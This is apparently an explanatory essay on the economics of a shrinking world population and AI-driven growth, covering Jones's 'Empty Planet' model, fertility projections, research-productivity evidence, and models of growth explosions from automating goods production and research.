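AI could overturn the premise that only people produce ideas. *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy*, an economics newsletter article, proposes treating AI policy as "digital pronatalism", since AI agents could add to research as additional people would. In Jones's model, the comparison applies only to the supply of ideas, because AI agents don't add to the population.

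If AI takes over research completely, living standards can keep rising while the population shrinks, provided that ideas do not become too hard to find. But another child would no longer add to the stock of ideas, so the planner would no longer have a reason to want more births than families choose. With Jones's logarithmic welfare function, faster income growth does not change the number of births either. The population would still fall toward zero by 0.5 percent a year, and the planner would now choose the same decline.

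If AI instead makes human researchers more productive, the planner's reason for wanting more births remains. A one-time doubling of the ideas each person produces doubles the growth rate of knowledge and therefore halves x. This would postpone the point of no return by about 20 years if it happened when TFP growth was 1 percent, and by about a century if it happened at the point of no return itself. If AI kept raising researchers' productivity year after year, knowledge could keep growing despite the population decline, and an additional person's ideas would never become worthless.

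Trammell drew the more modest conclusion that, even if society cannot escape the Empty Planet by raising births, a little more fertility or research funding raises the level at which technology stops improving. That might get technology to the point where AI can do the research. In reply, Jones agreed that small improvements could help but thought it "by no means obvious" that they would be enough.

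## The evidence that fewer people means fewer ideas

The Empty Planet can happen only if the population shrinks indefinitely and fewer people produce fewer new ideas. The evidence for a shrinking population has grown since Jones wrote. The link from people to ideas is much harder to test, and a large study of falling birth rates appears to contradict it.

### When the world population will peak

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the current edition, gives an 80 percent chance that the world population will peak this century. A decade earlier, the UN put the chance at around 30 percent. In its central projection, the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and slips to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary by a sustainability think tank. Women had 3.3 children on average in 1990. By 2024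 the figure was 2.25, write Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, who list these UN figures for individual countries and regions:

| | Births per woman, 2020–2025 | Population, 2024 | Population, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.57 | 345 million | 421 million |
| Western Europe | 1.54 | 199 million | 185 million |
| China | 1.02 | 1,419 million | 639 million |
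| South Korea | 0.72 | 52 million | 22 million |

The American population grows in this projection because the UN assumes high immigration and longer lives. Immigration doesn't increase the world's population, which is what matters for ideas that cross borders.

More than two-thirds of people live in countries with below-replacement fertility, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The world population is still growing because the large generations born when fertility was higher are now having children. This effect, which demographers call momentum, can delay a population peak by decades.

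*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect population to peak much sooner, at about 9 billion around 2056. They put the world's replacement rate nearer 2.2 than 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries, and they think fertility has probably fallen below it already. The UN's central projection is that fertility will fall below replacement about two decades from now. Recently, 37 countries together recorded 9.3 percent fewer births than the UN had projected, which also suggests that its numbers are too high.

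The main dispute is whether fertility will recover. In its statistical model, the UN assumes that fertility will partly recover in countries where it is very low. It might, because when women postpone having children, the yearly birth rate falls even if each woman eventually has as many as before, then rises again once the postponement ends. South Korea's fertility rate has risen for two years, though only to around 0.8 children per woman.

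Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no sign of a general recovery in fertility. They split the fertility of 236 countries since 1950 into a trend common to all of them and a separate trend for each. The common trend peaked in 1978, but the decline now comes from the separate trends, of which 219 are falling and none has levelled off. They write in their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". They conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. Generous financial support for parents has not reversed the decline in Singapore, where fertility fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade.

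A partial recovery in fertility would not prevent the Empty Planet. If South Korea's rate doubled to 1.6 and stayed there, its population would still shrink by about 0.9 percent a year without immigration. But even the lowest projections don't show that the decline will last for the centuries Jones's model covers. Even if no economic force pushes fertility up to 2.1, there may be none keeping it below that level either. The evidence makes it likely that the world's population will be shrinking by the end of this century, but we can infer little from it about the year 2400.

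### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

A smaller population lowers total output in almost any model. Benzell and colleagues simulated the world economy under the UN's 2017 population projection and its lower 2024 projection. They found that world GDP in 2100 is 10 percent lower under the 2024 projection, but output per worker grows at almost the same rate in both. However, they assume the rate of productivity growth, so the simulation cannot show whether a smaller population has fewer ideas.

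The best-known evidence on ideas comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the growth rate that research produces, divided by the number of effective researchers. They count effective researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the average wage of highly educated workers. A scientist paid twice that wage therefore counts as two researchers.

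Computer chips are the clearest case that Bloom and colleagues study. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law that amounts to growth of about 35 percent a year. They added up the research of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, and found that effective research input was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Because the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of 6.8 percent a year.

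For the US economy as a whole, research input rose 23-fold after the 1930s while TFP growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1 percent a year. This decline could be misleading if research had spread over more products while researchers remained as productive as ever on each one. So Bloom and colleagues also studied individual crops, medicines and firms, and found that research productivity had declined in most of them.

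### From research productivity to φ

The value of φ follows from the growth rate of knowledge, c × R^λ × A^(−β), where β is again 1 − φ. Growth in R raises this rate and growth in A lowers it, so

β = (λ × growth of R + yearly decline in the growth rate) ÷ growth of A

In the aggregate data, R grew by about 4.3 percent a year and A by about 1.65 percent, while A's growth rate fell by about 0.8 percent a year. If λ = 1, β is (4.3 + 0.8) ÷ 1.65, or about 3.1, which puts φ at about −2. If λ = 3/4, β is about 2.4 and φ is about −1.4, which Jones rounds to a less pessimistic −1.

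The estimates for chips are very different. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of only 0.2 and a φ of 0.8, because transistor density grew so fast. The value of φ depends on what counts as knowledge. The aggregate figure is more relevant to living standards, since doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not make anyone twice as rich.

### Challenges to the measurement

Some critics dispute how researchers are counted. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that as research expanded, it drew in people with less talent for it. Effective research input would then have grown more slowly than measured. If it had grown half as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, β would be 1.8 instead of 3.1, and φ would be about −0.8.

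Others object to using TFP to measure ideas, as Alexey Guzey and several co-authors did in a 2021 critique of the paper. TFP also reflects recessions, bad management and misallocated investment. Italy's TFP, for example, has fallen since about 2000, although Italian firms surely still know how to make what they made then.

*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort and colleagues, looks at patents instead. Over 46 years, patents per researcher at American firms rose, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. The link between patents and firms' growth stayed fairly stable, but the part of growth unrelated to patenting weakened. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can patent more for legal or strategic reasons, but the finding makes it less certain that easy discoveries are running out. If something else is slowing growth, such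 as weaker competition, governments might be able to reverse the slowdown. Whether ideas are getting harder to find also matters for AI, because ideas that are harder for people to find may be harder for machines to find too.

None of these disputes settles whether income has a ceiling. Even with Romer's φ of 1, there is a ceiling if the population shrinks forever, so φ only affects how high it is. The ceiling requires λ to be positive, meaning that fewer researchers make fewer discoveries, and Bloom and colleagues assume this instead of testing it. If TFP grew at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to research, their measure of research productivity would still fall whenever firms hired more researchers.

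To test whether research matters, we need cases where research changed and other things did not. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) used quirks in how the US National Institutes of Health rank grant applications, which give some fields more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An additional $10 million for a field led to about 2.7 more patents by private firms. This supports a positive λ for medical research over a few years, but it does not show how much less a world with half as many people would discover.

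### Low birth rates and growth since 1950

A more direct test is to compare countries with high and low birth rates. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) did this for about 100 countries from 1950 to 2020, using UN population data and national accounts. They also compared 722 US commuting zones, the local labour markets within which most people live and work.

The researchers relate a country's birth rate in one year to its economic growth starting 20 years later, when those children reach working age. They compare countries with similar initial incomes and similar numbers of younger and older adults. Current population growth is partly a result of economic growth, because booming places attract migrants and richer people live longer. Using births from 20 years earlier avoids that problem, but whatever kept births low, such as good schools, may also have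 raised later growth.

MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that a birth rate lower by one percentage point (one birth fewer per 100 people a year) is associated with about 22 percent higher GDP per worker 40 years after the births and 29 percent after 60 years. The paper it summarizes gives these figures in log points, and 22 log points are about 25 percent. "Worker" here means anyone aged 20 to 70, employed or not. For comparison, the world's birth rate fell by about two percentage points between 1950 and 2025, from 3.78 to 1.71 per 100 people. The timing fits the explanation, since incomes do not diverge until the smaller generation reaches working age.

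Total GDP shows no clear change, but the estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a gain or loss of a quarter. The result for GDP per worker is also fragile. The 50-year estimate falls from 23 log points in the basic comparison to 4, with a standard error of 12, after controlling for education, urbanisation and world region together. The American result is less sensitive to controls, with extra wage growth falling from 15 log points to 7 when all of them are included.

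Smith doubts the American result for a different reason. Talented people may have moved from places like Gary, Indiana, to places like Boston after 1970, and the knowledge industries may have followed them. Boston's wages would then have grown faster regardless of how many children its residents had in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues adjust wages for age, sex, race and education, but these adjustments cannot capture every difference in talent.

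### Why a shortage of young workers might raise productivity

Acemoglu and colleagues think that firms respond to a shortage of young workers by automating their tasks. If a country's birth rate is one point lower, it has about 16 percent fewer people of working age fifty years later. Labour earns roughly 60 percent of income, so that alone should lower output by about 10 percent. If total GDP has not fallen, technology and capital must have made up the difference, and the rise in TFP that Acemoglu and colleagues estimate is more than enough to do so.

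Other research supports the first step of this explanation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2022 that ageing countries adopt robots faster, especially in industries that employ many younger and middle-aged workers. French regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later patented more labour-saving technology. In the new study, countries with lower birth rates export more high-tech goods, and a larger share of their patents is for computing and communications. The evidence for automation patents is weaker, and the result is statistically significant only in the first decade.

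The Second World War helps to separate the effect of ageing from that of a smaller population. Military deaths removed mostly young men, while civilian deaths reduced the population without much change in its age structure. Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1 percent of the pre-war population were associated with 9.1 log points higher income per person in 1985. Civilian deaths on the same scale were associated with 3.6 log points lower income, though this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence is rough because war destroys far more than lives, but it suggests that a shortage of young people raises productivity and a smaller population does not.

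That distinction matters for the Empty Planet because a population cannot keep ageing forever. If birth and death rates stay constant, the shares of young and old stabilise while the total keeps shrinking. The shortage of young workers relative to older ones then stops getting worse, and the extra incentive to automate stops growing.

The paper's equations imply that the incentive eventually reverses. A supplier pays once to design a labour-saving technology and earns more from it in a larger economy. Fewer young workers make the technology more valuable if the number of older workers stays the same. But if the number of young workers, the number of older workers and the amount of capital all halve, the supplier's market halves while the design cost stays the same, so the supplier has reason to invest less. Acemoglu and colleagues hold the number of older workers fixed, which they consider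 a good approximation for about five decades.

### Ideas that every country shares

Acemoglu and colleagues write that their results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. That claim is too strong for Jones's model. In his model, all countries share the loss of ideas, and the statistical method removes anything that affects every country equally in a given period.

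The data also include no period in which world population fell. It tripled between 1950 and 2020, and the number of researchers rose much faster, so a country with few births could still import ideas from a growing world. Most countries in the sample are also far from the technological frontier, so rising TFP there may mean that firms adopted existing technology. The patent results concern the share of patents that cover labour-saving inventions, not the total number of inventions.

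This reply shows how Jones's theory could be consistent with the finding, but it is not evidence for the theory. The same reasoning implies that low birth rates might help the world more than the estimates suggest. If German engineers invent a robot because of a labour shortage and Brazilian factories then use it, the comparison misses that benefit too. Ideas also cross borders imperfectly, so if losing domestic researchers were very harmful, countries with few births should have done at least somewhat worse than others. The study finds no sign of that.

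Comparing regions that could not share ideas avoids the problem. Smith cites a 1993 study by Michael Kremer that makes this comparison for the period after the last ice age, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa and from one another. When Europeans arrived thousands of years later, the regions with more land, and so room for more people, generally had more advanced technology. Jones's theory predicts this, and the effect is large. But the comparison covers only five regions, and they also differed in many other ways, including the plants and animals available for farming.

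The record since 1950 may also be a poor guide to much lower fertility. Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, calculates that a population with 1.56 births per woman would shrink to about 40 percent of its size after a century, while one with 0.75 would shrink to about 3.5 percent. No country in the data has had a decline close to the second. With Jones's values of λ = 1 and β = 3, a worldwide decline that fast would cap income at only about 1.24 times today's level. Fumio Hayashi (2025) reports that lower birth rates help growth in countries above replacement fertility and hurt it in countries below, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that this result depends on the sample and method.

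Low birth rates have probably not harmed the countries that had them, and may have made them somewhat richer per worker. The claim that a shrinking world would discover less is still an inference from theory, studies of research funding and distant history. I think Jones is probably right to assume that fewer people means fewer ideas, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

### Researchers the world has yet to train

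The number of researchers can keep growing for a long time after the population peaks, because most of the world does little research. UNESCO's 2021 science report lists about 4,400 researchers per million people in the United States, 1,300 in China and 250 in India, using figures from 2017 and 2018. If China and India had matched the American rate, the world would have had about 19 million researchers instead of 9 million.

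Rich countries have untapped talent too. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) estimated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. A fourfold increase in research input would offset about 140 years of population decline at 1 percent a year. But the additional researchers might be less productive than existing ones, as Ekerdt and Wu's argument suggests, unless barriers rather than lack of talent kept them out.

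China's reserve of potential researchers is also shrinking. The UN projects that China will have 639 million people in 2100. If the same share of them were researchers as in the United States in 2017, China would have about 2.8 million researchers, only about 50% more than in 2018. India's potential is larger, because it has far fewer researchers today and its population should hold up better. The largest reserve may be in sub-Saharan Africa, which had only about 120 researchers per million people in UNESCO's count and will account for most of the world's population growth this century. How long the supply of researchers keeps rising therefore depends heavily on schools and universities in the countries that now have the fewest researchers.

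## When automating research produces a growth explosion

If machines could do research, an economy could use some of its output to build more of them, and their discoveries would raise output further. Aghion and colleagues worked out how strong this feedback must be for growth to explode, in a chapter they first circulated in October 2017 and published in 2019.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. It might be 5 percent in one decade, 50 percent in a later one and 500 percent after that. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is what mathematicians mean by a singularity. Futurists use "singularity" for both. Aghion and colleagues interpret the 1993 prediction by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge as Type II, and the inventor Ray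 Kurzweil's prediction for about 2045 as Type I.

### Machines that make all the goods

The first of their four examples leaves research alone. Machines can do every task in producing goods, including building more machines, and ideas keep arriving at a steady rate. Output is then

Y = A × K

where K is the stock of machines. Normally, extra machines add less and less because there are no extra workers to run them. Here they need no workers, so twice the machines make twice the output. If the economy invests a share s of its output and machines wear out at the rate δ (delta), output grows at

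growth of A + s × A − δ

The middle term is the number of new machines funded each year by the output of each existing machine, and it rises as ideas make machines more productive. Suppose A grows by 2 percent a year, the economy invests 20 percent of output, machines wear out at 5 percent a year, and each machine initially produces 35 percent of its value a year. Output growth then rises from 4 percent in the first year to 11 percent after 35 years, 25 percent after 70 and 53 percent after 105, which is a Type I explosion.

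If the flow of ideas stopped, as it does in the Empty Planet, A would stop rising and growth would no longer accelerate. But output would still grow at the constant rate s × A − δ, which is 2 percent a year with the starting values above. Fully automating goods production would therefore prevent stagnation even without new ideas, as long as natural resources lasted.

How fast such growth could be depends on what an AI worker costs. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent in a year. The paper assumes that AI software as efficient as the brain needs 10^15 calculations per second, which put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time. Even with no new ideas, growth would then pass 30 percent if the economy invested at least a fifth of its output, as many countries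 do. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. If the true figure is 10^16, an AI worker costs ten times as much, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would offset the higher cost in about eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

### Machines that make all the discoveries

In the second example, people still produce the goods and machines do all the research. This can lead to a Type II explosion. To explain why, the economist Matt Clancy pictures technology as a staircase in *What if we could automate invention?* Each step up lets the economy build ten times as many robot inventors, but the next step takes twice as much inventing. The robots therefore climb each step in a fifth of the time the previous one took. If the first takes a century, the second takes 20 years,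 the third 4 years and the fourth less than one. The times for all the steps add up to 125 years, so the robots would climb infinitely many steps by then. If the number of robots less than doubled with each step, every step would take longer than the last and there would be no explosion.

The equation behind this is the idea production function with machines as the research input:

new ideas per year = K × A^φ

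The stock of machines depends on output, and output depends on ideas. As a first approximation, Aghion and colleagues let the stock of machines rise in proportion to A. Replacing K by A gives

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

where dA/dt is the yearly increase in knowledge. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of knowledge is A^φ. When φ is 0, it is constant. When φ is positive, it rises as knowledge accumulates. To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^(1+φ) and add up from today, when knowledge is A_0, to year t:

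A_0^(−φ) − A^(−φ) = φ × t

The right-hand side increases steadily with time. The left-hand side cannot, because A^(−φ) shrinks towards zero as knowledge grows, so the difference never exceeds A_0^(−φ). Knowledge reaches infinity when the two sides meet at that value, which happens in year

t* = 1 ÷ (φ × A_0^φ)

Since A_0^φ is today's growth rate of knowledge, the singularity comes 1 ÷ (φ × today's growth rate) years from now. With growth of 2 percent and φ at 0.5, that is 100 years. With φ at 0.1, it is 500. The table follows the same equation for three values of φ, always starting from 2 percent growth, with today's knowledge set to 1:

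| Years from now | Knowledge, φ = 0.5 | Growth | Knowledge, φ = 0 | Growth | Knowledge, φ = −2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 4 | 4% | 2.7 | 2% | 1.7 | 0.7% |
| 90 | 100 | 20% | 6.0 | 2% | 2.1 | 0.4% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 200% | 7.2 | 2% | 2.2 | 0.4% |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 7.4 | 2% | 2.2 | 0.4% |

Assuming that machines keep pace with ideas overstates the speed of the explosion. An economy builds its machines out of past output, so when growth accelerates, the stock of machines falls behind. Aghion and colleagues show that this delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it, because the growth rate of knowledge eventually exceeds A^(φ/2), which has the same form as before with half the exponent.

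A negative φ prevents a growth explosion, and estimates from aggregate US data put φ near −2. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, therefore conclude that automating research alone would probably not sustain even steady exponential growth if the population were constant. If the population were growing, long-run growth in income per person would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

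Growth could still surge temporarily. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months, so research effort could rise many times over before the need for human labour elsewhere in the economy held it back.

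### Partial automation and the strength of the loop

In the third example, machines do only some of the tasks in each sector and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which gives the equations

Y = A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α)

new ideas per year = K^m × S^λ × A^φ

L is the number of workers and S the number of human researchers, both constant. The automated share is α in goods and m in research. Aghion and colleagues find a Type II explosion whenever

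[σ ÷ (1 − α)] × [m ÷ (1 − φ)] > 1

The first bracket is the percentage by which the stock of machines eventually rises when knowledge rises by 1 percent. The second is the percentage by which knowledge eventually rises when the stock of machines rises by 1 percent. Their product is the further percentage rise in knowledge that an initial 1 percent rise produces by adding machines. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

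If σ = 1, φ = −2 and α = 1/3, roughly capital's share of income today, one percent more knowledge leads to 1.5 percent more machines. Even if machines do all the research, the extra machines add only 0.5 percent to knowledge. The next round adds 0.25 percent and the effect dies out, so no amount of research automation is enough to make growth explode. If α is 0.8 instead, one percent more knowledge leads to 5 percent more machines. When m is 0.6, these machines add exactly 1 percent to knowledge and the loop just sustains itself. When m is higher, growth explodes.

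Automating goods production can therefore overcome ideas that get harder to find, although it does nothing to make them easier to find. What it does is remove the shortage of workers that limits how many machines each discovery pays for. The next table gives the share of research tasks that machines must exceed for an explosion, with σ at 1:

| Automated share of goods tasks, α | φ = 0.5 | φ = −1 | φ = −2 |
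|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

As α approaches 1, the required share approaches zero for any φ. Trammell and Korinek therefore find that fully automating goods production and automating even a little research produces an explosion, however fast ideas get harder to find.

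The condition also answers an objection in *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. The essay calls explosive growth a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions, because if the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns set in and growth settles down. That is true when technology improves at a fixed rate, as in the first example, but not when machines also produce the technology. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate from the American estimates that, with research fully automated, any exponent above about 0.68 is enough for explosive growth, which is a demanding condition but not a knife-edge.

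A more serious weakness is that the example assumes an elasticity of 1. At that value, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another, so machines that do 60 percent of research can push discovery to infinity while human researchers do the other 40 percent at their old pace. Aghion and colleagues regard an elasticity below 1 as the natural case, and an explosion then requires automating 100 percent of research. The example is still good evidence that automating goods production strengthens the loop, but it is poor evidence that growth would explode at a share of 0.6.

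### A proof that needed repair

Trammell and Korinek derive the condition quickly by assuming that machines grow in proportion to output, which makes K proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)). Substituting this into the idea production function makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to A^(σm/(1−α) − (1−φ)). The growth rate rises with A when this exponent is positive, which is the condition above. But in an accelerating economy, machines grow more slowly than output, so a full proof has to track machines and knowledge together.

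The published chapter had such a proof, but its last step was wrong, although the condition was correct. Trammell noticed the mistake and supplied a correct proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents a shorter one, which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found in December 2025. Jones had long used the problem to test AI models.

The shorter proof replaces the two stocks with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). This removes the diminishing returns of each stock to itself, and, leaving depreciation aside, what remains is

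- dk/dt proportional to a^(σ/(1−φ))
- da/dt proportional to k^(m/(1−α))

Each quantity now feeds only the other, and multiplying the two exponents gives the loop gain. Combining the equations shows that a eventually grows at least as fast as some constant times a^p, where p is above 1 exactly when the loop gain is above 1. This has the same form as the equation in the second example, with p in place of 1 + φ, so when p is above 1, both a and knowledge reach infinity at a finite date. Depreciation subtracts an amount proportional to k, but in the explosive case this becomes too small to matter as the stocks grow.

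### Intelligence that improves itself

The fourth example is closest to what futurists have in mind. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that an intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Aghion and colleagues split tasks into cognitive and physical ones and let cognitive productivity improve itself by the equation already solved:

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^(1+φ)

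Here φ describes the search for better AI rather than the search for ideas in general. If φ is positive, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

Infinite intelligence need not mean infinite output. If physical tasks are essential and intelligence cannot replace them, its direct effect on output may be modest. But a superintelligence might also invent ways to make physical work more productive. Aghion and colleagues make the rate of such inventions proportional to A_cog raised to some positive power and conclude that physical productivity explodes too. However, if that power is smaller than φ, physical productivity is still finite when intelligence becomes infinite, because the burst of invention is too brief. And if physical technology has a maximum, physical productivity cannot grow past it.

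Several kinds of research, including AI research, might also speed one another up. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and Halperin extend the loop condition to a network of research sectors.

### Tasks that resist automation

With an elasticity below 1, a single task that machines can't do is enough to rule out a permanent explosion. Trammell and Korinek reply that human abilities are finite. People keep inventing new kinds of work, but they do all of it with the same mental and physical abilities, so machines with those abilities could do the new work too. The cost of robots wouldn't keep people in the remaining tasks forever either, because as long as wages rise and the cost of a capable robot does not, the robot eventually becomes cheaper. Both replies are about what must happen eventually, and they don't establish when.

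Erdil and Besiroglu add that incomplete automation could still bring a large one-time gain. Suppose machines supply nine tenths of all tasks in practically unlimited quantity, and people move to the remaining tenth. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Whether that counts as an explosion depends on how long it takes. Growth would average 30 percent a year only if the whole change took less than 18 years. A slower transition is plausible, and Jones and Tonetti find that weak links, like the tasks left to people here, make the acceleration remarkably slow.

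### Fishing out and the burden of knowledge

φ may be low because the best ideas are gone or because people struggle to master what others already know, and the difference matters a great deal once machines do the research.

Economists call the depletion of good ideas "fishing out". Aghion and colleagues write that AI might be a far better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond". The same could hold for AI research itself, where the easiest improvements may also come first.

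The burden of knowledge, by contrast, comes from the limits of the human brain, and a machine that could absorb a whole field would escape much of it. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl in which new technologies are combinations of old ones, and ideas get harder to find partly because a brain can consider only a few old technologies at once. A larger AI system could consider more at once.

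Machines might also avoid two other limits of human researchers. People exchange information slowly, whereas an AI developer can spend more money on one large, well-integrated system rather than many separate ones. Developers can also copy their best model as often as they like, which Trammell and Korinek call running "copies of Einstein", so expanding research need not lower the average talent, as it may among people. With a correction for this decline in talent, Ekerdt and Wu's estimates put λ ÷ (1 − φ) at about 3/5 instead of 1/3. Automating research alone would still not produce an explosion, because the ratio would have to exceed 1. But if research were fully automated, an explosion would require the automated share of goods tasks to exceed only 0.4 instead of 0.67.

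Nobody knows how much of the measured decline in research productivity comes from fishing out and how much from human limits. The estimates of φ describe research done by people, so they are probably too pessimistic for machines. But if the number of possible technologies is finite, φ must fall without limit as researchers use them up, and every loop of this kind eventually stops. With machines doing 95 percent of goods tasks and all research, φ would have to fall below −19 before the loop gain dropped to 1, so growth could accelerate for a long time first.

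Some research cannot go faster no matter how many people or AIs work on it. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years, and the next trial may depend on its result. In the growth models that Trammell and Korinek review, this can limit how fast knowledge grows. Automation then raises growth to that limit but no further, unless new technology raises the limit. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell points out that most studies of AI and growth, including his own with Korinek, rely on semi-endogenous theory, in which a shortage of researchers holds growth back. In some rival theories, growth is held back because firms lose the incentive to innovate when new inventions displace old ones too quickly. More researchers, human or artificial, would not solve that problem.

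### Physical law

The laws of thermodynamics would limit even a superintelligence. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have made only modest efficiency gains, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of their heat they can turn into work. If a task is essential and its productivity has a ceiling, output stays finite even if productivity in every other task is infinite.

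Energy use shows how soon exponential growth meets such limits. If energy use grew by about 2 percent a year, it would equal the output of every star in the Milky Way within 2,500 years, according to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*. At 30 percent a year, it would reach that level in a little over two centuries.

Those who predict a growth explosion accept that limits exist but ask how far away they are. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise this objection rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow. They appear to allow a lot. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth in sunlight, and that the owners of natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income. If output needed energy in fixed proportion, the economy could grow roughly 5,000-fold before it used all the sunlight.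 That would take about 430 years at 2 percent growth but only 32 years at 30 percent, so an explosion would be possible but short.

Scarce resources can also slow growth long before they stop it. Suppose machines take over all goods production, but 5 percent of income always goes to owners of land, which is in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the growth rate then settles at 20 times the growth rate of technology rather than rising forever. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when capital receives a third of income. The fixed supply of land turns a Type I explosion into very fast exponential growth, though the difference would matter little to people living through it. If resources are harder to replace than in this example, their share of income rises as everything else becomes abundant, and growth eventually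 depends on how quickly researchers learn to use less of them.

### How to read an infinity

Growth models have predicted infinity before. *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, projected that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster did not take this literally, as Time reported that year. The population in 2026 is somewhat more than eight billion.

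The curve described the past well, though its projection of the future was wrong, and the mechanism behind it was much like the machine loop. More people had more ideas, more ideas produced more food, and more food kept more people alive. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when people began to respond to higher incomes by having fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. The Empty Planet may follow when the human loop breaks, but AI could close the loop again.

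*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) offers a different explanation: population growth could not keep accelerating once it was changing as fast as a human life-span allows. The paper's predicted population peak in 2030 looks too early compared with the UN's central projection of the mid-2080s. But machines face a similar limit, because the loop cannot run faster than factories can build and install the next generation of machines.

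*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The fit was good, and the model projected infinite output around 2047, give or take 16 years. It put the chance of avoiding an explosion at 1 in 10^69. A probability that small can only reflect the form of the equation, which puts no limit on growth. The equation also seems to be missing something, because growth was faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted from earlier history, and has been slower than predicted since 1990.

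Open Philanthropy lists the impossibility of infinite output among the main objections to forecasts of explosive growth. Output cannot become infinite, but this does not rule out explosive growth before the economy reaches a limit. In the path from the earlier table with φ at 0.5, growth passes 20 percent after 90 years, when knowledge is 100 times today's level. The equation must fail before the singularity in year 100, and how long before depends on the ceiling on knowledge. The economy would reach a ceiling of 100 times today's level in year 90, one of 10,000 times in year 99, and one of a million times a few weeks before year 100. The date of the singularity is a fair estimate of when an accelerating economy would hit its limit, provided that the limit is high.

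If the ceiling is low, no explosion will be visible. If knowledge could only double, the economy would reach the limit after 29 years, when growth would be 2.8 percent a year and nobody would yet have noticed anything unusual. The four examples don't show how high the ceiling is, because Aghion and colleagues left it out of the equations to find out when growth accelerates. The physical limits on energy seem to leave room for an economy thousands of times larger than today's. The number of useful ideas left to find is much less certain.

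## Partial automation against a shrinking population

Charles Jones's closing question at the GovAI webinar was whether AI would come soon enough to avoid the Empty Planet. The question applies to partial as well as full automation of research, because for some time machines will probably do part of the research and people the rest, while the number of people eventually falls. Benjamin Jones had just suggested how such gradual automation might help: "the more you automate the more you leverage the people who are left".

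Aghion and colleagues apply their formula for this leverage to constant and growing populations, but it also works for a shrinking one.

### Fewer researchers on fewer tasks

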